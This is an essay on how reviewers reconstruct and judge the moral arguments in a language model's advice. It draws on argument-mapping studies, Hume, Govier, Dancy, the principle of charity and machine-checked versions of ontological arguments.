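Some recent studies had students map arguments with the help of a language model, but they don't yet show much about what the model adds. Crudele and Raffaghelli (2025), in *Gotcha! Enhancing Argumentation as a Basis for Critical Thinking*, studied 17 undergraduates who used both mapping and ChatGPT. They concluded that the model helps as part of structured teaching rather than when students use it without guidance. In their earlier study, *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, students' text comprehension and critical thinking improved over four days of mapping, but there was no comparison group.

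*Argument-Mapping Using ChatGPT to Enhance the Quality of Scientific Arguments for Students* reports that nursing and teacher-training students in Indonesia wrote clearer and better structured arguments after a course of mapping with ChatGPT. A before-and-after comparison cannot establish whether ChatGPT, the mapping or the extra writing practice caused the improvement.

Larger experiments are possible. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which researchers at Bocconi University studied the effects of ChatGPT access and critical thinking training on more than 1,000 students. However, the training was in causal reasoning, not argument mapping.

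### What this means for reviewing moral advice

Training probably helps beginners avoid some common mistakes. Twardy says his students' most common mistake was drawing joint reasons as separate ones. They also memorised the Rabbit Rule but failed to apply it for half the semester, usually leaving out the most important premise. One of his examples is an editorial arguing that Australia should provide safe injecting rooms for heroin users because they reduce deaths. The missing premise is that Australia should cut its death rate if it can do so without other significant social costs. On a map, an instructor can see at once that the "should" in the conclusion doesn't appear in any stated premise. A reviewer who can spot this gap will be better at checking a model's moral advice.

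But most of the tests in these studies have an answer key. A typical question on the California test states that Susan and Andrew both eat out when Mark is late for dinner, and asks which of several statements must be true. The paragraph about the sister's affair has no answer key, and two trained reviewers could still disagree about where her wish to know belongs on the map. None of these studies shows that training would lead them to the same map, or that the map they agreed on would be right. There is separate evidence on whether people reconstructing an argument agree. Van Gelder writes that even philosophers can find it surprisingly difficult to map a short text faithfully.

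People who took the same course may produce very similar maps of a language model's advice without being any closer to what the text meant. The Princeton instructors often sent students a sample solution along with their corrections. Students who learn from these solutions may also pick up their teachers' habits of interpretation, including how general to make an unstated moral premise.

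## Must a general moral principle be added to the premises?

Textbooks usually answer yes. According to a student summary from Oxford University Press, nobody can establish a moral conclusion without a moral premise. A standard moral argument therefore has a general moral principle and a non-moral claim as its premises. When a writer leaves out the principle, the reconstructor should assume the argument is meant to be valid and add a plausible principle that makes it valid.

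The advice to add a general moral principle requires that the premises include a moral claim and that this claim be general. It is much easier to show that the first requirement is necessary than the second.

### From "is" to "ought"

The need for a moral premise is usually traced to the philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume complained that every moral writer he had read began with statements about what is the case and then suddenly moved to statements about what ought to be. He thought "ought" expressed something new, so the writers should have explained how it could follow from statements about what is the case.

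Hume's claim that facts alone cannot entail a moral conclusion was part of a theory of morality. He had just argued that someone who examines a murder will never find its wrongness among the facts, only in their own disapproval of it. Textbooks keep the logical claim and leave the theory aside. Gibbons and Kingsbury (2024), in *Implicit premises*, give the example of someone who argues that schools should have a more comprehensive literacy programme because some people finish school unable to read. A critic could accept this and any number of other facts about literacy and still deny the conclusion without contradiction.

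The rule has technical exceptions, but hardly anyone gives advice in such a form. Brun and Betz note that the rule holds strictly only if each sentence is either entirely about what ought to be or not about it at all. For instance, "He lied, so either he lied or he ought to be in prison" is valid even though its premise only states a fact.

Hume's point does not require a general principle. Gibbons and Kingsbury repair the literacy argument by adding the premise that if some people leave school unable to read, schools should have a better literacy programme. With this premise, the argument no longer derives an "ought" from an "is" alone, even though the premise applies only to this one question.

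### Cheap validity

Gibbons and Kingsbury add a linking conditional, like the narrowest premise considered for the sister argument. Such a premise can make any argument valid, however bad, so software can add one automatically. Their example is "Fish can't ride bicycles, therefore the moon isn't made of green cheese", which becomes valid once the reconstructor adds "If fish can't ride bicycles, then the moon is not made of green cheese".

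Feldman (2014), in *Reason and Argument*, calls this "cheap validity". He doesn't think it makes a bad argument good, because a reviewer can reject the new premise. The flaw has moved from the inference to a premise, where it may even be easier to see. He objects instead that the conditional often lets the reconstructor avoid stating the idea behind the argument.

Reviewers can test a general principle on other cases. Feldman considers the argument that the government should not carry out executions because they intentionally cause someone's death. He adds the principle that no one should intentionally cause anyone's death, and then refutes it. If killing a man were the only way to stop him from setting off a bomb that would kill millions, killing him would be acceptable. A defender could make exceptions for self-defence and for preventing even more deaths, but the argument would then need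 another premise, that executions serve neither purpose. Someone who supports the death penalty because they think it deters murderers could reject that specific premise, although the original argument didn't mention deterrence.

In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier argues that the linking conditional should never count as a missing premise, because anyone able to judge the conditional could have judged the original step. She also draws on a Lewis Carroll story in which a Tortoise accepts premises A and B but won't conclude Z until "If A and B, then Z" is written down as a premise. The longer argument then relies on a longer conditional, which the Tortoise also wants added, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without another premise that permits it. So the fact that a person relies on a step doesn't show that they left out a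 premise.

Govier has a different objection to adding general principles. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that since it would not be shocking to sterilise a woman after her twentieth child, the number could be lowered until it was small enough to control the population. Govier thinks this argument is plainly mistaken. But a reconstructor who adds "Whatever is permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme but socially significant case" attributes to Hardin a sweeping claim that he never made and that is much easier to attack.

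Feldman advises preferring a true broad generalisation to a true narrow one, and a true narrow one to a false broad one. This works only if the reconstructor can find a true generalisation. Gibbons and Kingsbury discuss the argument "Co-sleeping is risky for the baby. So no one should do it." They add the premise that no one should do anything with a baby that carries a risk to the baby, and immediately reject it because it would rule out taking babies in cars. They say that the arguer probably meant an unacceptable risk, but that adding this would be doing too much of the arguer's work. A parent who had compared the risks sensibly but hadn't explained the comparison would get the same verdict as one who had never thought about them.

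### Principles that other reasons can outweigh

The co-sleeping principle fails because it forbids every risk, however strong the reasons for taking it. Jonathan Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, calls this kind of principle absolute. He contrasts it with a contributory principle, under which a feature only counts for or against an act and is called a pro tanto reason. W. D. Ross built his moral theory on contributory principles in 1930. In his view, a promise always counts in favour of doing what one promised, but something more important can outweigh it.

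Pro tanto principles make it possible for there to be genuine reasons on both sides, but they don't reach a verdict by themselves. Suppose a model tells a user that he should help a friend move house on Saturday because he promised to. A full reconstruction needs something like this:

1. You promised to help your friend move house on Saturday.
2. [A promise to do something is a pro tanto reason to do it.]
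3. [No reason against helping your friend is as strong as this one.]
4. [If you have a pro tanto reason to do something and no reason against it is as strong, you should do it.]
5. Therefore, you should help your friend move house on Saturday.

Premises 2 and 4 will seem obvious to most people, so the argument depends mainly on premise 3, which covers everything else that might matter on Saturday. A reviewer can refute premise 3 by finding a stronger reason, such as a sick child, but can hardly prove that none exists.

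Feldman's principle is that a person should do whichever available action has the best overall balance of harms and benefits. He applies it to a defence of research on a parasite that causes diarrhoea. The research causes around 10,000 to 20,000 mouse-weeks of discomfort a year, and the disease kills more than 100,000 children a year. The reconstructed argument is valid, and its key premise is that doing the research is better overall than not doing it, which Feldman finds reasonable. He counts unfairness as a harm, but a critic who thinks some acts are wrong however much good they do would still reject his principle.

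### Argumentation schemes

Another option is to drop the requirement of validity and use argumentation schemes, like those that OVA offers as labels. Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno catalogued these patterns of argument in a 2008 book. One is the argument from negative consequences: an act would probably have bad results, so one should not do it. Its critical questions are how likely the bad results are, what evidence supports this, and whether the act would also have good results.

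If a model tells someone not to lend her brother money because he will gamble it away, the conclusion stands for the time being. It loses its support if a critical question has no good answer, for example because the brother stopped gambling years ago. Valid arguments are different, since adding a premise can never make them invalid. Schemes therefore suit advice, which people often give knowing only some of the facts.

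Brun and Betz would treat a scheme as they treat an undercut, by adding a general premise to the argument. The critical questions would then suggest objections to that premise. But "One should not do anything that would probably have bad results" is false, because almost everything worth doing has some bad results. A reviewer using the scheme can admit this and still think that the brother's gambling is a good reason not to lend him money. With schemes, though, there is no clear point at which the reviewer has asked enough questions.

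### Comparing cases without a rule

Some moral arguments contain no principle because they compare two cases. In her article on abortion, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a person who unexpectedly finds herself connected to a violinist who will die without the use of her body. Thomson argues that if this person has no obligation to stay connected, then a woman who is pregnant against her will has no obligation to support the fetus, since the two cases are alike in the ways that matter.

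A reconstructor could make this argument valid by adding "No one has an obligation to keep another being alive with her body if she did not agree to it." In *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, Govier objects to such premises. The rule would apply directly to pregnancy, so the violinist would be unnecessary and the result would not be an argument by analogy. The rule is also less certain than the case. People often use an analogy because they feel sure about one case and don't know of a rule that covers both cases.

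Govier thinks a reviewer should look for relevant differences between the cases. The test is one of consistency, so if a court sends one thief to prison for three years and another for three months, some difference between them should justify it. A critic of Thomson might say that the fetus, unlike the violinist, is the woman's own child. The two sides would then have to discuss why that matters, and they may well end up discussing principles. Govier mentions Shaw and Ashley, who agree that analogies are a distinct type of argument but think that a full account of which similarities are relevant requires a background theory. Even if they are right, people may work out that theory by arguing about the cases, and it need not be a premise that Thomson left out.

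In 1971, Carl Wellman described another type of argument without a rule, which he called a conductive argument. In this type of argument, someone gives several separate considerations and weighs them together against those on the other side.

### Dancy's challenge

Everything so far is compatible with the view that true moral principles exist but are hard to state. Dancy doubts that moral reasoning needs them. His position, particularism, rests on the claim that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case, a reason against it in another, and irrelevant in a third.

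Dancy begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. The appearance no longer supports "red" at all, rather than being outweighed by stronger evidence. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. He says it may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that hardly counts in favour of doing it.

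This is a problem for pro tanto principles as well as for absolute ones. Dancy asks what would follow if he promised not to keep his next three promises. He suggests that in some peculiar cases like this, a promise may be no reason to do what one promised. If so, premise 2 in the argument about moving house is false and the reconstruction is unsound, even though the user's promise to his friend is still a good reason to turn up on Saturday. The reconstructor added the claim that promises always count, which was not in the model's justification.

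Dancy also questions whether there was an argument to complete. When someone says "That is stealing, and therefore you should not do it", he takes them to mean that the act is wrong because it is stealing. On this reading, the speaker is giving a reason, not deriving a conclusion from premises, so no principle is missing. Hubert Marraud has taken the dispute beyond ethics by asking whether arguing about anything depends on general rules for what one can conclude from what, as Alhambra (2024) explains.

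### The generalist reply

Generalists think that moral thought depends on principles, and they can answer Dancy's examples by adding conditions to the principles. They might say that a promise counts in favour of an act only if the act is not immoral and nobody forced the promise. Dancy replies that these conditions are not reasons. The fact that nobody forced you to promise is not a reason to help your friend move; it only allows the promise to be a reason. He seems right, but this matters less for reconstruction, because a premise can help make an argument valid without being a reason for the act, and a reviewer can usefully check a premise such as "Nobody forced you to promise".

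A feature's effect can also vary between cases and still follow a rule. In his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Richard Holton gives the example of a compost heap full of worms, which thrive at a certain level of acidity. Adding something acidic is good for a heap that is too alkaline and bad for one already too acidic, and a simple principle about acidity explains both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a similar reply by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who also argue that people could not judge new cases reliably unless moral reasons followed a limited number of patterns. Critics answer that people gain knowledge in other areas without principles, so this argument is not decisive.

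Holton's view is a compromise that fits reconstruction well. He accepts that no finite list of principles could settle every moral question, because for any principle someone can think of a further fact that would reverse its verdict. But he thinks each true verdict may still follow from some true principles and the facts. He compares this to arithmetic, where no finite set of axioms yields every truth, although each truth follows from some set of axioms.

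Holton deals with the further facts by adding a clause to each principle that amounts to "and that's it". The principle about lying becomes "If an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other moral principle overrides this one in the circumstances. If the lie would protect someone from a murderer, the argument is still valid, but the premise "that's it" is false. A reconstructor who follows Holton can therefore add a principle without claiming that it has no exceptions. The reviewer then has to judge whether anything else matters, as with premise 3 in the promise argument.

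### When a model weighs several considerations

Imagine that a user asks whether she should move her father, who has early dementia and lives alone, into a care home. The model gives this constructed reply:

> He has fallen twice this month, and you can't be there every day. But he understands the risk and badly wants to stay in his own home. I would arrange daily carers for now and not move him.

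The reply mentions considerations on both sides but states no rule. A reconstructor following the textbook method might add the premise "No one should move a person who understands the risks out of their home against their wishes." A father who understands the risks but keeps leaving the gas on and endangering his neighbours is an easy counterexample. The premise also makes the falls irrelevant, although the model plainly treated them as relevant. A linking conditional that listed all the facts would include the falls, but to judge it the reviewer would have to answer the user's original question.

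If the reconstruction uses pro tanto principles, it has one premise for the falls, one for the father's wishes, and another that his wishes matter more here. This is probably the clearest picture of the model's claims. It also exposes a weakness in the reply, which includes no reason for giving his wishes more weight.

A reviewer who prefers schemes would treat the point about falls as an argument from consequences and ask how likely a serious fall is if carers come every day. On Wellman's view, the reply is a conductive argument, so the reviewer should ask whether it is cogent rather than valid. Govier's method would help the reviewer judge this by comparing cases. Most people would let a father with a heart condition refuse risky surgery if he understood what he was refusing, so the reviewer can ask whether dementia makes a relevant difference. It might if the father with dementia understands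 the risk only on some days.

For a particularist, the father's understanding of the risk may be what gives his wishes their importance, rather than a separate reason to let him stay. A map that gave it its own line to the conclusion would then misrepresent the reply. The father who leaves the gas on would not count against the model's reasoning, since his case is different. But even Dancy agrees that two cases can deserve different verdicts only if they differ in some relevant way. If the model recommended a care home for another father in much the same position, a reviewer could reasonably ask what the difference was, although particularists disagree about whether the model must be able to name it.

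## How far can the reconstructor's choices change the verdict?

Two reconstructors can lead a reviewer to opposite verdicts on the same paragraph, even if the reviewer's beliefs about affairs and deception stay the same. Differences between reconstructions matter less when they only change which premise a critic has to reject.

### Four versions of one argument

The model's paragraph about the affair gave two reasons for telling the sister. One was that keeping silent would be a way of deceiving her. A reconstructor could get from that reason to the advice in at least four ways:

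| Version | What the reconstructor adds | Valid? | Verdict it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute principle | Deceiving someone is always wrong. | Yes | Unsound, because the added premise is false |
| Pro tanto principle | The fact that an act would deceive someone is a pro tanto reason against it, and nothing here outweighs that reason. | Yes | Sound if nothing outweighs it, but the model never claimed this |
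| Linking conditional | If keeping silent would be a way of deceiving your sister, you should tell her. | Yes | Depends on the added premise, which now contains the whole dispute |
| Argumentation scheme | People normally should not deceive each other. | No | Perhaps cogent, if the critical questions have good answers |

(The table leaves out the premise that not telling her would be keeping silent, and some connecting premises that nobody would dispute.)

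A surprise party is a counterexample to the absolute principle that all deception is wrong, but the model never stated that principle. The pro tanto version avoids the counterexample by adding a premise that nothing outweighs the reason against deceiving the sister. To judge that premise, the reviewer has to consider the sister's health, her children and how she would take the news, none of which the model mentioned. If the premise is true, much of the credit belongs to the reconstructor, who added it.

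The scheme version is not valid, so it cannot be sound, however good the reason is. The reviewer instead has to judge whether it is cogent, by asking whether silence is deception and whether anything makes this case an exception.

The linking conditional also causes a less obvious problem because, in standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its second half is true. A reviewer who agrees with the advice but thinks deception is irrelevant to it would therefore have to call the argument sound. By that standard, an argument from any true premise to any true conclusion is sound, even if the two are unrelated. To avoid this, the reviewer should read the conditional as a claim that the stated reason is enough to establish the conclusion.

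Suppose two reviewers, Ruth and Omar, both believe that silence would deceive the sister and that deception is sometimes justified. Ruth thinks it isn't justified here, but Omar thinks it is, because the sister is recovering from a serious operation and the news can wait.

Ruth has to call the absolute version unsound, since she believes that some deception is fine. She would call the pro tanto version sound, accept the linking conditional and find the scheme version cogent. So the reconstructor's choice reverses her verdict. Omar rejects the argument in every version. For him, the choice changes only whether he objects to the absolute principle, to the claim that nothing outweighs the deception, to the linking conditional, or to treating this as a normal case.

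The same test works for any choice a reconstructor makes. It changes the reconstruction while keeping the reviewer's beliefs fixed, and shows whether the verdict changes or only the objection.

### A textbook argument about abortion

Gibbons and Kingsbury (2024), in *The Principle of Charity*, discuss an argument that goes straight from "Abortion is deliberately killing an innocent human being" to "it's morally wrong". They try four premises that would close the gap:

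- Killing is wrong.
- Killing humans is wrong.
- Killing innocent humans is wrong.
- Deliberately killing innocent humans is wrong.

They reject the broadest premise because almost everyone thinks it is fine to kill plants for food. Killing in self-defence is a counterexample to the premise about humans. The premise about innocent humans fails because a driver who cannot stop in time when a child runs into the road may kill the child without doing wrong. They recommend the narrowest premise because it is the most plausible and probably what the arguer meant, but they leave open whether it is true.

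A person who opposes abortion and accepts only the narrowest premise would have to call one of these reconstructions sound and the other three unsound. But the choice of reconstruction doesn't change the verdict for someone who denies that a fetus is a human being in the relevant sense, because all four state that premise.

Even the narrowest premise is open to dispute. Many people think a doctor may help a dying patient who asks to die, which would be deliberately killing an innocent human being. A reconstructor could make an exception for people who consent, but would then have to add that the fetus does not consent. Each repair makes the principle easier to accept but takes the argument a little further from what its author said.

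### When one of the reasons fails

Suppose a reviewer of the sister paragraph decides that silence is not deception, because the user has not lied to her sister. If the two reasons are separate, the argument from the sister's wish to know is unaffected and may still be sound. If they are joint, they form a single argument, which is unsound because one of its premises is false.

The argument also fails if the reconstructor draws the premises as a chain, where silence counts as deception only because the sister would want to know. Her wish to know then supports the advice only through the claim about deception.

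Treating two reasons as separate can weaken an argument. Someone might think that we needn't tell people everything they want to know, or correct every false belief they hold, but should speak up when both reasons apply. This person would accept a single argument that combines the two reasons, but reject two arguments that each rely on only one.

One published example comes from the debate about climate engineering, or large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate to counter climate change. In *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020) translated part of this debate into formal logic, starting from an argument map that Betz and his colleague Cacean had made in a study for the German research ministry.

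One claim on the map was that climate engineering is irreversible, and another was that irreversible interventions are wrong because they narrow the options of future generations too much. Betz and Cacean had drawn the second claim as support for the first. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller instead made the two claims joint reasons for the conclusion that climate engineering is wrong. This seems better, since the wrongness of irreversible interventions is not evidence that climate engineering is irreversible.

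The change affects the same map's objection that preventive measures against climate change are also irreversible to some extent. If these measures are not wrong, then not all irreversible interventions are wrong, and the joint argument fails. On the original map, the objection attacked the claim that climate engineering is irreversible, but it doesn't contradict that claim. A reviewer who used that map could have dismissed the objection as irrelevant and let the argument stand.

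### Does a longer list make an argument weaker?

Reconstructors also differ in how finely they divide premises. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each premise, and the premises are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the reviewer's confidence in the others. The chance that all of them are true is then 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each premise:

- With three premises, it is 0.9³, or about 0.73.
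- With eight premises, it is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

A reviewer might call a valid argument sound if there is a better than even chance that all its premises are true. By that standard, the reviewer would accept the argument with three premises and reject the one with eight.

Sometimes this is a real difference. The longer list may make claims that the shorter argument did not depend on, in which case there are more ways for it to go wrong. Dividing a premise can also show the reviewer that they were too confident in it. For example, "Keeping silent about the affair would be a way of deceiving your sister" could become three premises:

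- Your sister believes that her husband is faithful.
- Your silence would help to keep her believing it.
- Helping to keep someone in a false belief by silence is a way of deceiving them.

A reviewer who was 90% confident in the original premise may not have considered that the sister might already suspect something. If they now think this is a real possibility, they should be less confident in the original premise.

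If a reviewer splits one premise into three without learning anything new, their overall confidence in the argument should not change. To remain 90% confident in the original premise, they need to be about 97% confident in each of the three parts. A reviewer who gives every premise 90%, however small, will judge long reconstructions weak merely because they are long.

A fixed threshold can also favour longer lists of premises. Suppose a reviewer accepts any premise that is at least 90% likely, and calls a valid argument sound if they accept all of its premises. They would reject a premise they think is 85% likely. But if the reconstructor splits it into two independent parts that are each 92% likely, the reviewer accepts both, although the chance that both are true is still about 85%.

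Independence is also often a poor assumption. The reviewer's doubts might all come from one source, such as the possibility that the user misread a text message and there was no affair. In that case, the probability that eight premises at 90% are all true could be 0.9. At the other extreme, if no two premises could be false together, it would be 0.2. Assuming independence gives 0.43, which is one possibility between these limits.

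The verdict also depends on how the premises are grouped into arguments. The full reconstruction of the sister paragraph had five premises. If each is independently 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.59. But the advice needs only one sound argument to support it, and the reconstruction contains two: the argument from her wish to know, with two premises, and the argument from deception, with three. The chance that at least one of them is sound is about 0.95, and the chance that the advice is right could be higher still.

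The number of premises is partly up to the reconstructor. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier tries to make a short argument by Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield valid. Toulmin and Goodfield argue that Lavoisier helped create our common-sense ideas about matter, so Voltaire's contemporaries had a different common sense, and we should therefore be suspicious when it seems obvious that fire is not a substance. Govier thinks that a reconstructor who doesn't add a conditional linking the premises to the conclusion, or a generalisation of that conditional, would need seven or more extra premises. One of them is that the common sense of Voltaire's time was created in his time. Most readers would be far more than 90% sure of that, so counting it like any other premise would penalise Toulmin and Goodfield because the reconstructor was thorough.

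A list can also contain premises that the argument doesn't need. The medieval philosopher Anselm argued for God's existence from the idea of something than which nothing greater can be conceived. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) reports that Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta reconstructed his argument with three premises, and later found with a theorem-proving program that one was enough. If the premises are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, dropping the other two raises the probability that every premise is true from 0.73 to 0.9. However, the remaining premise implies the conclusion by itself, so anyone who doubts that God exists has reason to doubt that premise to the same degree.

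### Formal versions of philosophical arguments

When a reconstructor translates an argument into formal logic, a computer can look for a proof that the conclusion follows or for a counterexample in which it doesn't. This prevents most errors about validity. But the reconstructor still decides how to translate the words, and small differences in translation can have large effects.

In notes from 1970, the logician Kurt Gödel gave a proof that a God-like being necessarily exists. Kirchner and colleagues describe how the theorem prover Leo-II found a contradiction in his assumptions, due to a missing clause, that philosophers had overlooked.

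Gödel defined an essence of an individual as a property that entails all of that individual's properties. One property entails another if nothing could have the first without the second. An impossible property, such as not being identical to oneself, entails every property because nothing could have it. It is therefore an essence of everything by Gödel's definition. Together with his other assumptions, this leads to a contradiction.

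When the logician Dana Scott copied out Gödel's argument, he added that an individual must have the property that is its essence. With this clause, the premises are consistent and the conclusion still follows. Gödel's original premises contradict each other, so they can never all be true. His argument is valid only for that reason, and it cannot be sound. A reviewer who believed all of Scott's premises would therefore call his version sound and Gödel's unsound. Most people would expect an individual to have its own essence, so Gödel may well have intended the clause.

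Scott's version has its own problem. It implies that everything true is necessarily true, so anyone who thinks some things could have turned out differently must reject at least one of its premises. The philosopher C. Anthony Anderson changed the definitions to avoid this, and a computer check confirmed that his argument is also valid. But his version allows more than one God-like being.

Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, re-proved these results in another program and recorded which assumptions each proof used. Scott's conclusion depends on the assumption that if one situation is possible from the standpoint of another, the second is also possible from the standpoint of the first. Not all systems of logic include this assumption. Earlier computer checks had found a counterexample to Scott's argument in S4, a common system without it.

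A logician who uses S4 would therefore call the argument invalid. If the reconstructor wrote the assumption as an extra premise, the same logician would call the argument valid but reject that premise. The reconstructor's choice changes the verdict on validity, but the logician objects to the same assumption in both cases.

The climate engineering study contains a simpler case. One argument in it has two premises: it is possible that society will be unable to control a risky technology over long periods, and if society cannot control it, a catastrophe is possible. The conclusion is that a catastrophe is possible. In the weakest standard logic of possibility, it follows only that a catastrophe is possibly possible. To make the argument valid, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to choose a stronger logic, in which whatever is possibly possible is possible. Hardly anyone who worries about such a catastrophe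 would see the step from "possibly possible" to "possible" as a gap in their reasoning.

A reconstructor can revise an argument until the proof works. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) describes seven rounds of work on an argument for God's existence by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. In the first round, the computer proved some of Lowe's intermediate conclusions but found a counterexample to the main one. The argument was valid from the second round on, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller preferred the version from the seventh, which has four premises and five assumptions about the logic and the meanings of terms.

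A reviewer who saw only the first version of Lowe's argument would call it invalid, even though the last version is valid. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller were looking for a valid version from the start, and revised the definitions, premises and logic until they had one that satisfied them. Their success shows that Lowe's ideas can be put into a valid argument, but it is much weaker evidence that the argument in his text was already valid.

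Similar additions appear in reconstructions of moral arguments. In the climate engineering study, the computer found a counterexample to each relation of support or attack that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tested, until they added an unstated premise. One argument was that stopping climate engineering abruptly could be catastrophic. To make this support the claim that climate engineering is wrong, they added the premise that climate engineering is wrong if it is possibly catastrophic. Someone who thinks doing nothing could also be catastrophic would probably have doubted the original step, and can now reject this premise.

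The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. He argued roughly as follows: I regard my purposes as good, and I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose. They are therefore necessary goods for me, so I have a right to them, and so does every other agent.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, produced a version of this argument that a computer verified as valid. They had to add premises about goodness and interference. They also changed the principle that "ought" implies "can" so that whatever ought to be the case ought to be possible, and they used an unusual notion of necessity, based on what is true whenever anyone says it.

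They call the problems they fixed minor, and argue that the revised "ought" principle is closer to Gewirth's own wording. But the argument depends heavily on the premise about goodness, which says that if something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and is possible, then it ought to be the case. A critic who doubts that my needing something creates any obligation would have objected to Gewirth's move from goods to rights, and can now object to this premise. For that critic, the computer check clarifies the disagreement but doesn't change the verdict.

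Different formal versions of an argument do not always lead to different results. In *Mechanized Analysis of Anselm's Modal Ontological Argument*, Rushby (2022) compared several published formalisations of an argument in the third chapter of Anselm's *Proslogion* and found them all essentially similar. He also showed that the argument is trivial given the rules for possibility and necessity.

Scholars still disagree about Anselm's argument in *Proslogion* II. Oppenheimer and Zalta (2022), in *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II*, defend reading his key phrase as a description of one particular thing, and compare this with reading it as an arbitrary name. The choice matters because a description of "the" greatest conceivable thing refers to nothing unless exactly one thing fits it.

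### Why generous reconstructors find few fallacies

A reconstructor's habits affect the verdict too. Govier observes that analysts who add premises freely but rarely add conclusions will find few fallacies in everyday arguments, while those who do the reverse will find many.

Suppose the model had also mentioned that the sister has always been honest with the user. One reconstructor might treat this as a friendly remark and leave it out. Another might add the conclusion "so you should tell her about the affair" but no further premise, and report a bad inference. A third might add both that conclusion and the premise that honesty should be repaid with honesty, and report a valid argument.

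If reconstructors always add enough premises to make an argument valid, the reviewer will never find a faulty step and can only criticise the premises. This need not make bad arguments look good. For example, Govier considers three premises that could be added to Hardin's argument about sterilisation and population control: a sweeping principle that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme one, a narrower principle that covers only operations, and a linking conditional.

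Surgeons may amputate a crushed leg to save a woman's life, but that hardly justifies amputating legs for a less urgent social goal. This example refutes both general principles. The linking conditional is no more believable than Hardin's original step. A reviewer who rejects that step will find the argument unsound whichever premise the reconstructor adds.

But if the reconstructor keeps adjusting a premise until it is true, as with the exceptions in the abortion argument, a weak argument can pass because someone else has improved it. The logician Stephen Thomas proposed a rule that would permit much of this adjustment. He would call an argument unsound only if every set of added premises that makes it valid includes a falsehood. Govier objects that there are indefinitely many such sets, so nobody could check them all.

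Thomas recognised the difficulty and said that, in practice, an argument can be judged unsound if every reasonable attempt to reconstruct it requires a falsehood. On this version of the rule, Hardin's argument is unsound. Ruth could not judge the model's argument from deception unsound just because the absolute principle is false, since the pro tanto version is a reasonable reconstruction and she believes all its premises. But two reviewers with the same moral views could still disagree about which reconstructions are reasonable.

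## How charitable should the reconstructor be?

A reconstructor choosing between readings usually turns to the principle of charity, the rule that readers should interpret an unclear argument in a strong or reasonable form. Stevens writes in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* that almost every critical thinking textbook includes the principle, usually in about half a page. But philosophers have argued about it for more than forty years. A strong reading can differ from a reasonable one, and either can depart from what the author wrote.

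### Three readings of one reply

Suppose a man's friend asks him for a loan of £500. He tells a model that she paid back an earlier loan a month late, and that he will need the money for his own rent in six weeks. The model gives this constructed reply:

> Don't lend it to her. She was late paying you back last year, so you will certainly never see this money again.

The reasoning is poor, because someone who pays late still pays. A reconstructor could write down any of these:

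- The strongest argument available: the friend may be late again, the man needs the money in six weeks, and people should not lend money that they may not get back before they need it.
- What a sensible person would have meant: the friend was late last year, so there is a real risk that she won't repay this loan on time.
- What the text and context support: the friend was late last year, so the man will never get this money back.

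A reviewer would probably approve of the first argument, find the second reasonable but thin, and reject the third. Only the third is close to what the model wrote. "Certainly never" is hard to read as a softer claim, and the model made no use of the rent, which the man had mentioned.

Michael Scriven's 1976 textbook gives the best-known statement of the principle but does not clearly separate these readings. Scriven told students to make "the best, rather than the worst, possible interpretation" of a text and to get as much sense and force out of it as they could. He also told them to look for what a sensible person would have meant, but without excusing the writer entirely.

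Govier's 1987 essay *A New Approach to Charity* distinguishes three kinds of charity. Truistic charity means reading carefully, with attention to irony and context, and is uncontroversial. Strong charity means looking for the most plausible and best-reasoned version of an argument, even if the wording counts against it. Moderate charity uses plausibility only to choose between readings that the wording and context support about equally.

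### An idea borrowed from translation

Some of the principle's authority comes from the philosophy of language. In 1959 Neil Wilson proposed that a translator who is unsure what a name refers to should pick whatever makes most of the speaker's statements true. Donald Davidson later argued that nobody could begin to understand foreign speakers without assuming they are right about most things. Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012), explains this with Davidson's example of Kurt, a German speaker. Someone who knows no German can work out what "Es regnet" means by noticing that Kurt agrees with it when it is raining, but only by assuming that he can usually tell when it is.

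Readers of an argument are rarely in this position. They already know the language, and the author is usually defending a claim that others doubt, so a reader who assumed the author was right would be taking sides. Govier therefore thinks Davidson's reasons for charity don't apply to reconstruction.

Charity can go too far even in translation. Govier cites Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett's discussion of a passage where Hegel says that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. A translator could remove the contradiction by choosing other words. Thagard and Nisbett object that Hegel seems to have meant it, and that removing it would fail to take him seriously.

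### Why read an argument at its strongest?

Scriven argued for charity on the grounds that it is unfair to attack someone for a slip of the tongue. It also wastes effort, because the author can easily correct the slip. If a reviewer refutes "you will certainly never see this money again", a defender of the advice can replace it with "you may have to wait for it", and the reviewer has to start again.

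Jonathan Adler thought the main reason for charity should be the search for truth. Govier reports that Adler followed the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people learn most from severe tests, and a critic tests a line of reasoning more severely by attacking its best version. The man learns very little about what to do if the model's clumsy case against the loan fails, but if the best case fails, there is probably not much to be said against lending.

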